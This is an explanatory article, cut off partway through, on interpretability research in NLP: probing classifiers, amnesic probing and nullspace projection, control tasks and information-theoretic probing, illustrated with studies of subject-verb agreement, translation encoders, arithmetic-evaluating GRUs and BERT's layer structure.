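# From probing to amnesic probing: testing whether a neural network uses the information it encodes

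## Probes, representations and interventions: the basic ideas

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a text from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that text. The property might be a word's part of speech, or whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Probes became a standard tool for studying language models in the second half of the 2010s, largely because people can't interpret those numbers by looking at them, as Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. If a probe predicts the property well, the numbers carry information about it, but the network may not use that information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed testing whether it does by deleting the property from the numbers, letting the rest of the network run, and seeing whether its output changes.

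A neural network for language consists of layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers) for every token (a word or a piece of a word) and computes a new vector from it. The vector a layer computes for a word or sentence is the *representation* of that word or sentence at that layer, written h. One can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Training determines how the network computes these entries, and nobody assigns them meanings.

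### Agreement, and two networks that handle it

English subject-verb agreement gives researchers a convenient property to look for. "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" needs "are" because its subject, "keys", is plural, even though the noun nearest the verb is singular. A noun like "cabinet", which stands between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number, is called an *agreement attractor*. A system that matched the verb to the most recent noun would get this sentence wrong, but it would get many others right, because in most English sentences that noun has the same number as the subject. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) trained a network that saw only the nouns before the verb, in order, and it still chose the right number about 95% of the time on sentences from Wikipedia. High overall accuracy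 is therefore weak evidence that a network has identified the subject, and accuracy on sentences with attractors is more informative.

Linzen and colleagues mainly studied the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a type of network widely used at the time. An LSTM takes in a sentence one word at a time and updates a vector, its hidden state, after each word. After "The keys to the cabinet", this vector, which had 50 entries in their experiment, must contain all the information a classifier uses to choose between "is" and "are". When they trained the LSTM to predict the number of the upcoming verb, it erred in 0.83% of all cases, in 5 to 7% when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, and in 17.6% when four attractors intervened. An LSTM they trained only to predict the next word did far worse, and fell below chance on the hardest sentences.

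They also plotted the network's activity over a few constructed sentences and found that one of the 50 entries consistently stored the grammatical number of the main subject, while another followed the number of the most recent noun. They cautioned that this analysis was far from complete. Still, it illustrates how a network can hold the right cue and the misleading one at the same time.

BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, introduced at Google, belongs to a different family, the Transformer. Each of its layers computes a token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens in the text, those to the left and those to the right. The base-sized version has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token at each of them. BERT learns mainly through *masked-word prediction*. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, hides most of them behind a special mask marker, and adjusts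 the network so that it predicts the originals from the surrounding words. To make a prediction, BERT's output layer takes the last layer's vector at the chosen position and turns it into a probability for every entry in a vocabulary of 30,000. (Not all of the chosen tokens disappear. Devlin and colleagues swapped a tenth of them for random tokens and left another tenth as they were, because the marker never turns up when people later adapt BERT to other tasks.)

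Masked-word prediction makes agreement easy to test, because one can hide the verb and compare the scores the model gives to its singular and plural forms. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, found that BERT was right in 96 to 97% of Wikipedia sentences, whether they had one attractor or four, though he had expected it to fail. On nonsense sentences, made by randomly swapping the content words of real sentences while keeping the grammar, the base-sized model was right 83% of the time. These results are only roughly comparable with the LSTM's, since BERT trained on more text and also has access to the words after the verb. Because those later words can reveal whether the verb is singular or plural, Goldberg dropped the Wikipedia sentences whose verb was "is" or "are".

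Both networks are now outdated. Today's large language models are mostly Transformers that predict the next word from the words before it, but they also compute a vector for each token at each layer, so the ideas below apply to them too.

Goldberg's behavioural test shows that BERT usually prefers the right verb, but not what inside the network produces that preference. A probe is a first attempt to examine the network's internals.

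### A probe as a direction and a threshold

Suppose a researcher runs a few thousand sentences through BERT, records the vector h at some layer for each, and labels each sentence +1 if its subject is plural and −1 if it is singular. The network stays *frozen*: its own weights do not change. A *linear probe* then computes the score

u·h + b

and answers "plural" if the score is positive and "singular" if it is negative. Here u is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and u·h is the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The number b shifts the cut-off point. Training consists of finding the u and b that make the fewest or smallest errors on the labelled sentences, and the researcher then measures accuracy on sentences kept aside.

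Geometrically, u is a direction in the space of representations, and the score measures how far along that direction h lies. The points that score exactly zero form a flat boundary at right angles to u, with the vectors that the probe classifies as plural on one side and the rest on the other. For a property with more than two values, such as part of speech, the probe has one row of weights per value and predicts the value with the highest score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, describes the linear probe in the same terms and contrasts it with probes that have additional layers and can therefore detect more complex patterns.

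A probe's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. In the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues collected, 68% of subjects were singular, so a probe that ignored h and always answered "singular" would score 68%. A property counts as *decodable* from a representation when a probe of a stated kind beats a baseline like that one. The kind of probe matters because a more flexible probe can decode some properties that no linear probe can.

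The same geometry offers a way to delete what a linear probe has found. Take the part of h that lies along u and subtract it:

h′ = h − (h·u / |u|²) u

where |u|² is the dot product of u with itself. This is *projection* onto the space at right angles to u. With u = (1, 1) and h = (3, 1), the dot product is 4 and |u|² is 2, so the formula subtracts 2 × (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1). The dot product of (1, −1) with u is zero. Start instead from (−2, 0), on the other side of the boundary, and the result is (−1, 1), whose dot product with u is zero too. After projection every input gets the same score, b, and the probe can no longer tell plural from singular.

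The projected vector is the point in that space closest to the original, and in this sense projection changes h as little as possible while still disabling the probe. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) make this argument for projection in *Null It Out*. They also point out that a second probe, trained afresh on the projected vectors, can often recover the property, because other directions may carry it as well. They therefore repeat the training and projection until new probes fail, a procedure they call iterative nullspace projection.

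### Observing and intervening

When atmospheric pressure drops, barometer readings fall and storms follow, so a low reading is a good reason to expect a storm. But pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses this example in its survey of theories that tie causes to what one could change by acting on them. In the simplest version, A causes B if and only if B would change under an appropriate manipulation of A. To manipulate the barometer appropriately, the experimenter has to set it independently of the pressure, for instance by following a randomising device. Otherwise the reading could still correlate with storms. Philosophers have objected that the definition is circular, since manipulating a thing already means causing a change in it. This is a fair objection to a theory of what causation is, but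 it does not matter to someone who only wants to know whether moving the needle affects the weather.

Probing is observation. Once the network has produced its vectors, the probe's accuracy depends only on those vectors and the researcher's labels. Belinkov notes that the network's original task is no longer involved at this stage. Elazar and colleagues hold that a probe's success is no evidence for or against the network's use of the property. One reason, mentioned by Barez and colleagues, is that a layer's vector may contain information that served an earlier step of the computation but that no later layer uses.

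An *intervention* on a network means overwriting part of its internal state and letting the rest of the computation run. Elazar and colleagues split the network into an encoder, which turns the input into h, and a classifier, which turns h into the output. The experimenter runs the same sentence with and without an edit to h, keeping everything else equal, and compares the outputs. If changing how h encodes a property changes the output, the network *uses* the property, in a working sense that philosophers have since tried to make more exact.

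The edit is the hard part. It should change the property completely and change nothing else, but a vector of 768 unlabelled numbers doesn't show how to separate one property from another.

### A toy model with three readers

A model small enough to check by hand makes the problem concrete. Let z be a property that is +1 or −1, equally often. Let w be a second property that equals z in 80% of inputs, with the mismatches split evenly between the two values of z. In the agreement example, z would be the number of the subject and w the number of the last noun before the verb. The hidden state has three entries:

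h = (z, z, w)

The state thus holds two copies of z and one of w. One of three simple rules, called "readers", then turns the state into an output. Reader 1 outputs the sign of the first entry. Reader 2 adds the first two entries and outputs the sign of the sum. Reader 3 outputs the sign of the third entry. If the value is exactly zero, the reader outputs either sign with equal probability.

| Share of inputs | z | w | Hidden state | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
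|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +1 | +1 | (+1, +1, +1) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 10% | +1 | −1 | (+1, +1, −1) | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 10% | −1 | +1 | (−1, −1, +1) | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 40% | −1 | −1 | (−1, −1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A linear probe with direction u = (1, 0, 0) and b = 0 recovers z on every input. This holds for every reader, because the reader plays no part in the probe's training or its test. Yet reader 3 uses neither copy of z. In the example, a network with reader 3 would produce "the keys to the cabinet is", while a perfectly accurate probe on its hidden state classified the subject as plural.

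Comparing the outputs with z doesn't show which readers use it either. Reader 3's answer matches z on 80% of inputs, a strong association like the one between barometer readings and storms. An intervention distinguishes the readers. If we reverse the sign of the first two entries and leave the third alone, readers 1 and 2 give the opposite answer on every input, while reader 3's answers don't change.

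That edit worked because we could see where z is stored. Now suppose the experimenter has found only the first copy and sets that entry to zero. Reader 1 then does no better than chance. Reader 2 still has the second copy, so its sum keeps the right sign and its output never changes. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that reader 2 does not use z.

Researchers studying a trained network don't know the formula for the reader or the layout of the state. They have the vectors, a probe that can read some property from them, and the ability to edit the vectors and observe the effect. The question is how far these let them determine whether the network uses the property, as readers 1 and 2 use z, or only encodes it.

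## Diagnostic classifiers and auxiliary prediction tasks, 2016 to 2018

Most early probing work aimed to compare *sentence embeddings*, single vectors that represent whole sentences and that other programs can take as input, rather than to explain how a network arrives at its output. Researchers usually compared two embedding methods by using each in a larger task, such as judging whether a review is positive, and seeing which scored higher. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, objected that such a comparison is very coarse and reveals little about what the vectors contain. They proposed a form of probing that they called "auxiliary prediction tasks", in which a classifier learns to predict one simple property at a time from the vector alone.

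Researchers in these years took a successful probe to show either that the property was decodable or, more strongly, that the model used it, and sometimes claimed both in the same paper.

### Length, word content and word order

Adi and colleagues compared two main ways of making a sentence vector. The simpler one averaged the vectors of the words, which came from word2vec, a program that learns one fixed vector per word. The other used an LSTM *autoencoder*, in which an encoder takes in the sentence word by word and a decoder is trained to recreate the sentence from the encoder's final vector. After training, they kept only the encoder. They trained both methods on a million Wikipedia sentences, with vectors of 100 to 1,000 entries.

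For the probes they used 200,000 of the encoders' own training sentences: 150,000 to train the classifiers and 25,000 each for tuning and testing. Every probe had one hidden layer and so was not linear. There were three tasks:

- **Length:** sort the sentence into one of eight ranges, from 5–8 words up to 34–70. Always choosing the most common range gives 20.1%.
- **Word content:** given the sentence vector and the vector of a word, decide whether the word occurs in the sentence. Chance is 50%.
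- **Word order:** given the sentence vector and the vectors of two of its words, decide which comes first. Chance is again 50%.

Probes on the LSTM vectors predicted sentence length with 82 to 87% accuracy once the vectors had enough entries, and their accuracy on word order reached 91% with 1,000 entries. Accuracy on word content peaked at 750 entries and then fell, although the decoder kept getting better at recreating sentences. Adi and colleagues suspected that a strong decoder can make up for a less informative vector. If so, probe accuracy is a poor guide to how well the whole system performs.

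The averaged vectors were the surprise. They gave 45 to 65% on length, and Adi and colleagues had not expected them to encode length at all. Perhaps certain words give long sentences away? To check, they replaced every word with a random one from the dictionary, and accuracy dropped only slightly. The explanation they settled on concerns the *norm* of the vector, its geometric length. Suppose the entries of the word vectors scatter around zero with variance σ², independently from word to word. The average of n such vectors with d entries each then has an expected squared norm of

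dσ²/n

so the norm shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The average of 20 words is about half as long as the average of 5. Between 30 and 33 words the difference is only about 5%, which fits their observation that the relation is clearest for short sentences. A linear probe might well have missed this, since a norm is not a position along any one direction.

An averaged vector encodes sentence length as a side effect of averaging, and nothing in the experiment except the probe uses that information. In terms of the toy model above, sentence length is a property that can be read from the state but that the model itself doesn't use.

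Averaging word vectors discards word order, so "the keys to the cabinet" and "the cabinet to the keys" have exactly the same average. Yet the probe could tell which of two words came first 70% of the time. When Adi and colleagues trained the probe on the two word vectors alone, without the sentence vector, its accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points. Most of the 70% came from the fact that some English words usually precede others. When the researchers shuffled the words of each sentence, accuracy for the averages fell to chance. With the LSTM, accuracy dropped sharply without the sentence vector and barely changed on shuffled sentences, so the LSTM's vector does carry the order.

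They started from the premise that if one cannot train a classifier to predict a property from a vector, then the vector does not encode the property, or at least not in a useful way. When a classifier succeeded, they described the vector as "encoding" or "capturing" the property. Their extra experiments support this modest claim for the LSTM. They did not claim that the decoder relied on the information the probes extracted.

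If word statistics can lift a probe to 70%, one remedy is to build sentences where those statistics don't help. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016) proposed this in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, using sets of sentences such as "the professor recommended the student" and "the student recommended the professor", which contain the same words but describe different events. In a small trial, they trained linear probes on 1,000 active and passive sentences that all contained the word "school", and tested them on 500 more. The probes had to decide whether the school was the *agent*, which does the action, or the one the action was done to. They scored about 48%, no better than chance, on two kinds of averaged word vectors, and 91.15% on vectors from Skip-Thought, an encoder that learns by predicting the neighbouring sentences.

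Ettinger and colleagues warned that sentences this simple allow shortcuts based on word order. The 91% accuracy is therefore good evidence that Skip-Thought vectors preserve word order, but weaker evidence that they represent who did what. Ettinger and colleagues claimed only that high accuracy shows that the vectors "give access to the information in question", and they compared the method to decoding brain activity in neuroscience.

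### Translation models

A translation model has its own main task, so one can at least ask whether it needs the information a probe finds. In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) trained classifiers on the vectors of translation encoders to predict syntactic properties of the English input. According to *Encodings of Source Syntax* (2020), a later study of the same question, Shi and colleagues found that the encoders captured even full syntactic parses.

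In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) trained LSTM translation models on transcripts of TED talks and froze them. They then trained a classifier with one hidden layer to predict each word's part of speech, or its full set of grammatical features, from the encoder's vector for that word. For Arabic-to-English translation, part-of-speech accuracy was 89.6% when the encoder took whole words as input and 95.4% when it took their letters. The difference makes sense because Arabic marks definiteness and plurals with prefixes and suffixes.

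Two results from Belinkov and colleagues bear on whether a model uses the information it encodes. In encoders with two layers, the vectors of layer 1 were better for predicting part of speech than those of layer 2 in every language they tried, yet adding the second layer improved the translations. They hypothesised that lower layers concentrate on word structure and higher layers on word meaning. This hypothesis goes further than their data, because they had not probed for meaning.

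They also varied the target language. Vectors from the Arabic–English model were the best for predicting Arabic morphology, those from the Arabic–Hebrew model were the worst, and German fell in between. This is surprising because Hebrew has a rich morphology much like that of Arabic, while English has a poor one, so one might expect a model that translates into Hebrew to need, and to encode, more Arabic morphology. Belinkov and colleagues suggested that the Arabic–English model did best because it translated better. But translation quality can't fully explain the result, because an Arabic-to-Arabic model that copied its input almost perfectly had vectors less useful for the probe. *Encodings of Source Syntax* describes the evidence on the target language's influence as mixed. Whatever the explanation, the result counts against reading probe accuracy as a measure of what the task demands.

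### Ten tasks and an untrained network

By 2018 there were many encoders, and researchers had devised many probing tasks of their own. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, published a common set of ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences taken from books. For the tense and number tasks, they made sure no target word appeared in both the training and test sentences, so a probe could not succeed by memorising word forms. Conneau and colleagues could not tell whether Shi and colleagues had taken this precaution.

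The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a probe with a hidden layer on four kinds of input. The LSTM processes the sentence once in each direction and keeps the largest value of each entry across positions. "Untrained" means its weights are random, but its input word vectors are not.

| The probe predicts | Most common answer | Averaged word vectors | Untrained LSTM | LSTM trained on English–French translation |
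|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length, in six ranges | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Whether two adjacent words have swapped places | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
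| Number of the object | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
| Whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Whether two clauses have swapped places | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 |

Averaged word vectors do very well on tense and number because verbs in the same sentence tend to share a tense, and nouns tend to share a number. The main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence in 95.2% of the test sentences for tense, and the subject's number was the most common number in 75.9% of those for subject number. A probe can therefore score far above chance on subject number without any information about which noun is the subject, much as Linzen and colleagues' noun-only network could on agreement.

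An untrained LSTM with random weights matches one trained to translate on the replaced-word task, and is less than half a point behind it on tense. Someone who had looked only at the last column would naturally have credited these abilities to training. Conneau and colleagues concluded that the architecture alone makes a good deal of information readable. Training did raise accuracy by 4.5 points on subject number and by 10 on top-level phrases, but it lowered accuracy on word content by 30 points.

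They claim little more than that the information is present, writing that a successful tense classifier shows that the encoder is "storing readable tense information". They also looked for indirect evidence that the information is used. Across more than 40 sets of sentence vectors, they correlated probe accuracy with performance on larger tasks such as sentiment classification, and found that accuracy on the word content probe correlated positively with performance on every task. They inferred that these tasks require little abstract knowledge and that a system can do fairly well on them from the words alone. That is plausible, but the evidence is only correlational, and encoders that preserve words may do well on sentiment for some other reason.

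Other researchers used looser terms for what their tasks measured. In *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension*, Kim, Patel and colleagues (2019) built nine tasks around words such as "not", "but" and "without", and described the scores as a measure of a model's understanding of those words.

### Which strategy does a network follow?

The strong claim appears most clearly in work on arithmetic. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained networks to evaluate expressions like "(5 − ((2 − 3) + 7))", which used only addition, subtraction and numbers from −10 to 10. The networks received one symbol at a time, brackets included, and had to produce the result at the end. Most of the *gated recurrent units* (GRUs) they trained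 learned to evaluate expressions longer than any in their training data. A GRU, like an LSTM, updates a hidden state after each symbol, and this state had only 15 entries.

How might such a network do it? Hupkes and colleagues wrote down two procedures. In the *recursive strategy* one works out each bracket separately, stores the unfinished result of the surrounding bracket, and combines the two when the inner bracket closes. In the *cumulative strategy* one keeps a single running total and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives, which requires remembering whether the brackets so far have reversed the sign. Both give the right answer, but the intermediate values differ:

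| After taking in | Recursive: value of the current bracket | Cumulative: running total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| the last bracket | −1 | −1 |

For example, after the 3, the inner bracket has the value 2 − 3 = −1, while the running total is 5 − 2 + 3 = 6, because the minus sign before the bracket turns the subtraction of 3 into an addition.

Hupkes and colleagues then trained a linear *diagnostic classifier* for each column, to predict its values from the 15 entries of the hidden state at every step. They kept it linear so that it would read out information already in the hidden state and not do the arithmetic itself. On 5,000 expressions of nine numbers, the predictions correlated with the recursive strategy's values at r = 0.52 and with the cumulative strategy's values at r = 0.95. Another classifier recovered whether the next number should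 be added or subtracted, with 93% accuracy on expressions of this length.

They had stated in advance that accurate predictions by a diagnostic classifier would indicate that the information is "indeed computed by the network". They concluded that the GRU follows a strategy close to the cumulative one, which is a claim about how the network gets its answers.

The comparison is better evidence than an ordinary probe would provide, because it tests two detailed hypotheses and one fits far better. Hupkes and colleagues also reported that the classifier for the better hypothesis was inaccurate on expressions whose brackets all nest to the right, like (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))), although the cumulative strategy predicts no special difficulty there. The decoded total also changed smoothly from symbol to symbol where the real total jumps or stays the same. So the network does something that resembles keeping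 a running total, but a third procedure that nobody specified might match its behavior just as well.

A deeper gap in the inference is that the 0.95 doesn't show that the network uses the running total throughout the expression. The network computes its answer as a weighted sum of the entries in its final hidden state, so at the last symbol it must use a quantity equal to the running total, but the two strategies agree at that point. Halfway through the expression, where they disagree, the 0.95 shows only that something close to the running total can be read from the state. The network might carry this quantity along while using other entries to reach the answer. Testing this would require changing the total in mid-expression and seeing whether the answer changes with it. In 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues tried an intervention of this kind on a language model. Hupkes and colleagues warned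 that a more complex classifier applied to the GRU's gates, the components that control what it keeps in memory, might infer features "not actually used by the network".

### The pipeline in BERT

The best-known probing result from around this time concerns BERT. Before neural networks took over, programs for analysing text usually identified parts of speech first, then syntax, then meaning. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported finding the same order in BERT's layers. They used eight labelling tasks, mainly on the large, 24-layer version of BERT, and kept the model frozen. The probe took the model's vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicted a label, such as whether two phrases refer to the same person.

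They located each property in two ways. One was to let the probe use all layers at once, as a weighted sum. For each task the probe learned a set of positive weights s₀ to s₂₄ that add up to one, and the average layer, weighted by these numbers, is the *centre of gravity*:

Σ ℓ · s_ℓ

A high value means that the probe found the upper layers most useful. The other was to train a series of probes, the first with access only to layer 0 (the word vectors before any context), the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on, and to record the gain Δ_ℓ that each new layer brings. The *expected layer* is then

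Σ ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

with both sums starting at layer 1. If accuracy went from 80 at layer 0 to 90, 94 and 95 over three layers, the gains would be 10, 4 and 1, and the expected layer (10 + 8 + 3)/15 = 1.4.

Both measures gave the same order: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The 12-layer BERT showed much the same order. But the largest gains mostly came in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed this difference to easy examples that a probe can guess early from shallow cues. That may be right, but because the two measures disagree about the layers, the order is a much firmer finding than any claim about which layer handles which task.

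In their abstract, Tenney and colleagues wrote of "the regions responsible for each step" and of a model that revises its earlier decisions. Their example is a sentence about baseball that begins "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs". Probes on the lower layers label Toronto as a place. In higher layers, once the probes for semantic roles have identified Toronto as the one that got smoked, the label changes to an organisation, the team. These labels come from a series of separately trained classifiers, not from BERT itself, so the change is consistent with BERT settling the question in that order but does not establish it. They acknowledged in their paragraph on limitations that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used".

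Later readers sometimes dropped that caveat. *Comparing BERT against traditional machine learning text classification* (2020) cites the result as showing that BERT adapts to the classical pipeline, and proposes viewing the model as a more dynamic generalisation of that pipeline. Elazar and colleagues later tested the pipeline directly with amnesic probing.

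## Does the probe find the property or learn it?

A probe is itself a trained model, so it can reach high accuracy in two ways. It may read out a property the network has already computed, or it may learn the task from its own labelled examples and use the network's vectors only to tell inputs apart. Researchers usually give the probe many examples. The training part of the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed newspaper text that several of the studies below use, has about 950,000 labelled words, and a classifier with a thousand hidden units can memorise a great deal from them.

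### Encoders that have learned nothing

Conneau and colleagues had already found that an LSTM with random weights came close to a trained one on a few tasks. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, looked into why. They trained LSTM encoders on translation, language modelling and two other tasks, and compared them with encoders whose weights and word vectors were all random. A probe with one hidden layer predicted each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from its vector. In a harder version, it chose among 1,327 "supertags", which describe a word's grammatical role in detail. The table gives accuracy in per cent, next to a baseline that always picks the word's most common tag.

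| Task and share of probe training data | Word's most common tag | Untrained encoder | Best trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, all | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags, all | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, the untrained encoder is only about 3 points behind the trained one on part-of-speech tagging. With 1% of the data, roughly 400 sentences, the gap grows to 20 points and the untrained encoder falls below the baseline.

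Zhang and Bowman attributed the untrained encoder's accuracy to memorisation. A random LSTM still mixes each word with its neighbours, so different contexts produce different vectors. Given enough examples, a probe can learn to identify the nearby words and memorise the tags that go with each combination. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from the vector, and the probes did better on the untrained encoders than on any trained one. The trained encoders' advantage on tags therefore can't come from making neighbouring words easier to identify, and they concluded that trained encoders do represent syntax. That is a fair reading of the gap between the two encoders, but the 97% still doesn't measure what the network learned in training, since this probe gets 93.8% on an untrained encoder.

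Belinkov and colleagues found part of speech easier to predict from the first layer of a translation model than from the second, and suggested that the layers specialise. Zhang and Bowman found the same pattern in untrained encoders (93.7% against 90.5%), so the difference may come from the way LSTMs are stacked.

Limiting the probe's training data separates trained from untrained encoders, but the gap is 3 points or 20 depending on how much data is removed. Nothing in the method determines the right amount.

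### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained encoder and replaced the labels. Their method relies on the difference between a word *type*, such as "cabinet", and its *tokens*, the individual occurrences of "cabinet" in the text. For part of speech it works as follows:

1. For each word type in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with the same frequencies as the real tags.
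2. Give every token of that type the same tag, whatever the sentence. If "cabinet" draws "adverb", it is an adverb everywhere.
3. Train a probe of the same design on these labels and measure its accuracy on new sentences.
4. Subtract this *control accuracy* from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the *probe selectivity*.

Knowing grammar doesn't help the probe predict the random tags. It has to recognise each word and remember the tag that word was assigned, so its best possible score is the share of test tokens whose word type occurred in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

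Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that consists of a layer of context-free word vectors (layer 0) and two LSTM layers that run over the sentence in both directions. These are their results for layer 1, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
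| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The hidden layer raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang inferred that the small gain on the real tags may be due to the probe's own capacity. The most popular way of restraining probes was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, but it did not reliably help. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units helped, with almost no loss of accuracy.

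They accepted that a researcher might sometimes prefer a less selective probe. When the task was to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with a hidden layer was right 92.3% of the time and the simplest probe 89.0%, although the more accurate probe had slightly negative selectivity. They took the difference in accuracy as a sign that simple probes can't extract some of the syntactic information in ELMo.

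Control tasks also changed how layers compare. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.0% on ELMo's layer 2 and 97.1% on an untrained LSTM, so judging by accuracy alone, layer 2 seems to have gained nothing from training. But selectivity was 8.8 for layer 2 and 1.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggested that a probe on the untrained network gets its score from word identities, which are harder to recover from layer 2.

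This explanation exposes a weakness in the measure. Hewitt and Liang had argued that only the probe can learn a control task, but it can only do so if the vectors let it recognise the words. Selectivity therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe: the same linear probe scores 20.6 on the untrained network, 26.0 on layer 1 and 31.4 on layer 2. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a similar objection. Its method gets the labels by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier on its vectors, which should leave little room for a probe to learn the task. It still reached 74.48% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

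### Why "how much information" is the wrong quantity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the choice between finding a property and learning it. If probing is meant to measure how much a representation tells us about a property Z, they argued, the natural quantity is the *mutual information*

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the *entropy* of the property, the average uncertainty about its value in bits, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing h. Nobody can compute H(Z | h) directly, but a probe's average loss gives an upper limit on it. If the probe assigns probability p to the correct label, its loss is −log₂ p bits. Suppose singular and plural are equally common, so H(Z) = 1 bit, and a probe always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. Its loss is 0.15 bits, so h carries at least 0.85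 bits of information about number.

Because a better probe tightens the estimate, Pimentel and colleagues concluded that one should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex, contrary to the usual advice. They also asked why researchers should penalise a probe for memorising, since learning words is largely memorisation. They pointed out that the ideal probe for a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training.

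Their next step undermines the whole enterprise, including their own version of it. By a theorem called the *data-processing inequality*, no computation on a sentence S can increase the information it carries about Z. Let enc be the encoder that turns S into its vectors. If two different sentences never get exactly the same vectors, then some function enc⁻¹ recovers the sentence from them, and applying the theorem twice gives

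I(Z; S) ≥ I(Z; enc(S)) ≥ I(Z; enc⁻¹(enc(S))) = I(Z; S)

The first and last quantities are the same, so all the quantities are equal. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the plain sentence does. The assumption that different sentences get different vectors is mild, because there are only countably many sentences but a continuum of possible vectors, if we ignore computer rounding as Pimentel and colleagues do.

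The result holds for encoders other than BERT, even useless ones. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an encoder that assigns each sentence its own whole number. These numbers have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors do. Similarly, an encrypted document has the same mutual information with the topic as the original document does. Mutual information counts anything one could extract with unlimited effort, so it can't distinguish a good encoder from a trivial one.

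Pimentel and colleagues' measurements were slightly at odds with the theorem. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context, in 11 languages. A vector that reflects the context should never contain less information than one that depends on the word alone. Yet BERT left less uncertainty about part of speech than fastText in only five languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. They attributed this to the difficulty of training the probes on finite data, so even large and carefully tuned probes were partly measuring how easy the information was to extract. They called for a rigorous definition of *ease of extraction* but did not offer one.

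Two of them, Pimentel and Cotterell, soon revised the argument in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They called the 2020 conclusion rather unintuitive and traced it to the assumption that the probe knows the true probabilities. They defined a version of mutual information for a learner with limited data, for which the data-processing inequality fails and an encoder can make information available. A large representation can even make such a learner's predictions worse. With very little data, BERT's vectors led to worse predictions than the tag frequencies alone, because the learner overfitted.

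### Counting the cost of learning

Voita and Titov (2020) published a measure of ease in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, a month before Pimentel and colleagues asked for one. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the vectors for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe helps, because a label that it predicts with probability p takes only −log₂ p bits to send. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the message must also include the bits needed to convey the probe.

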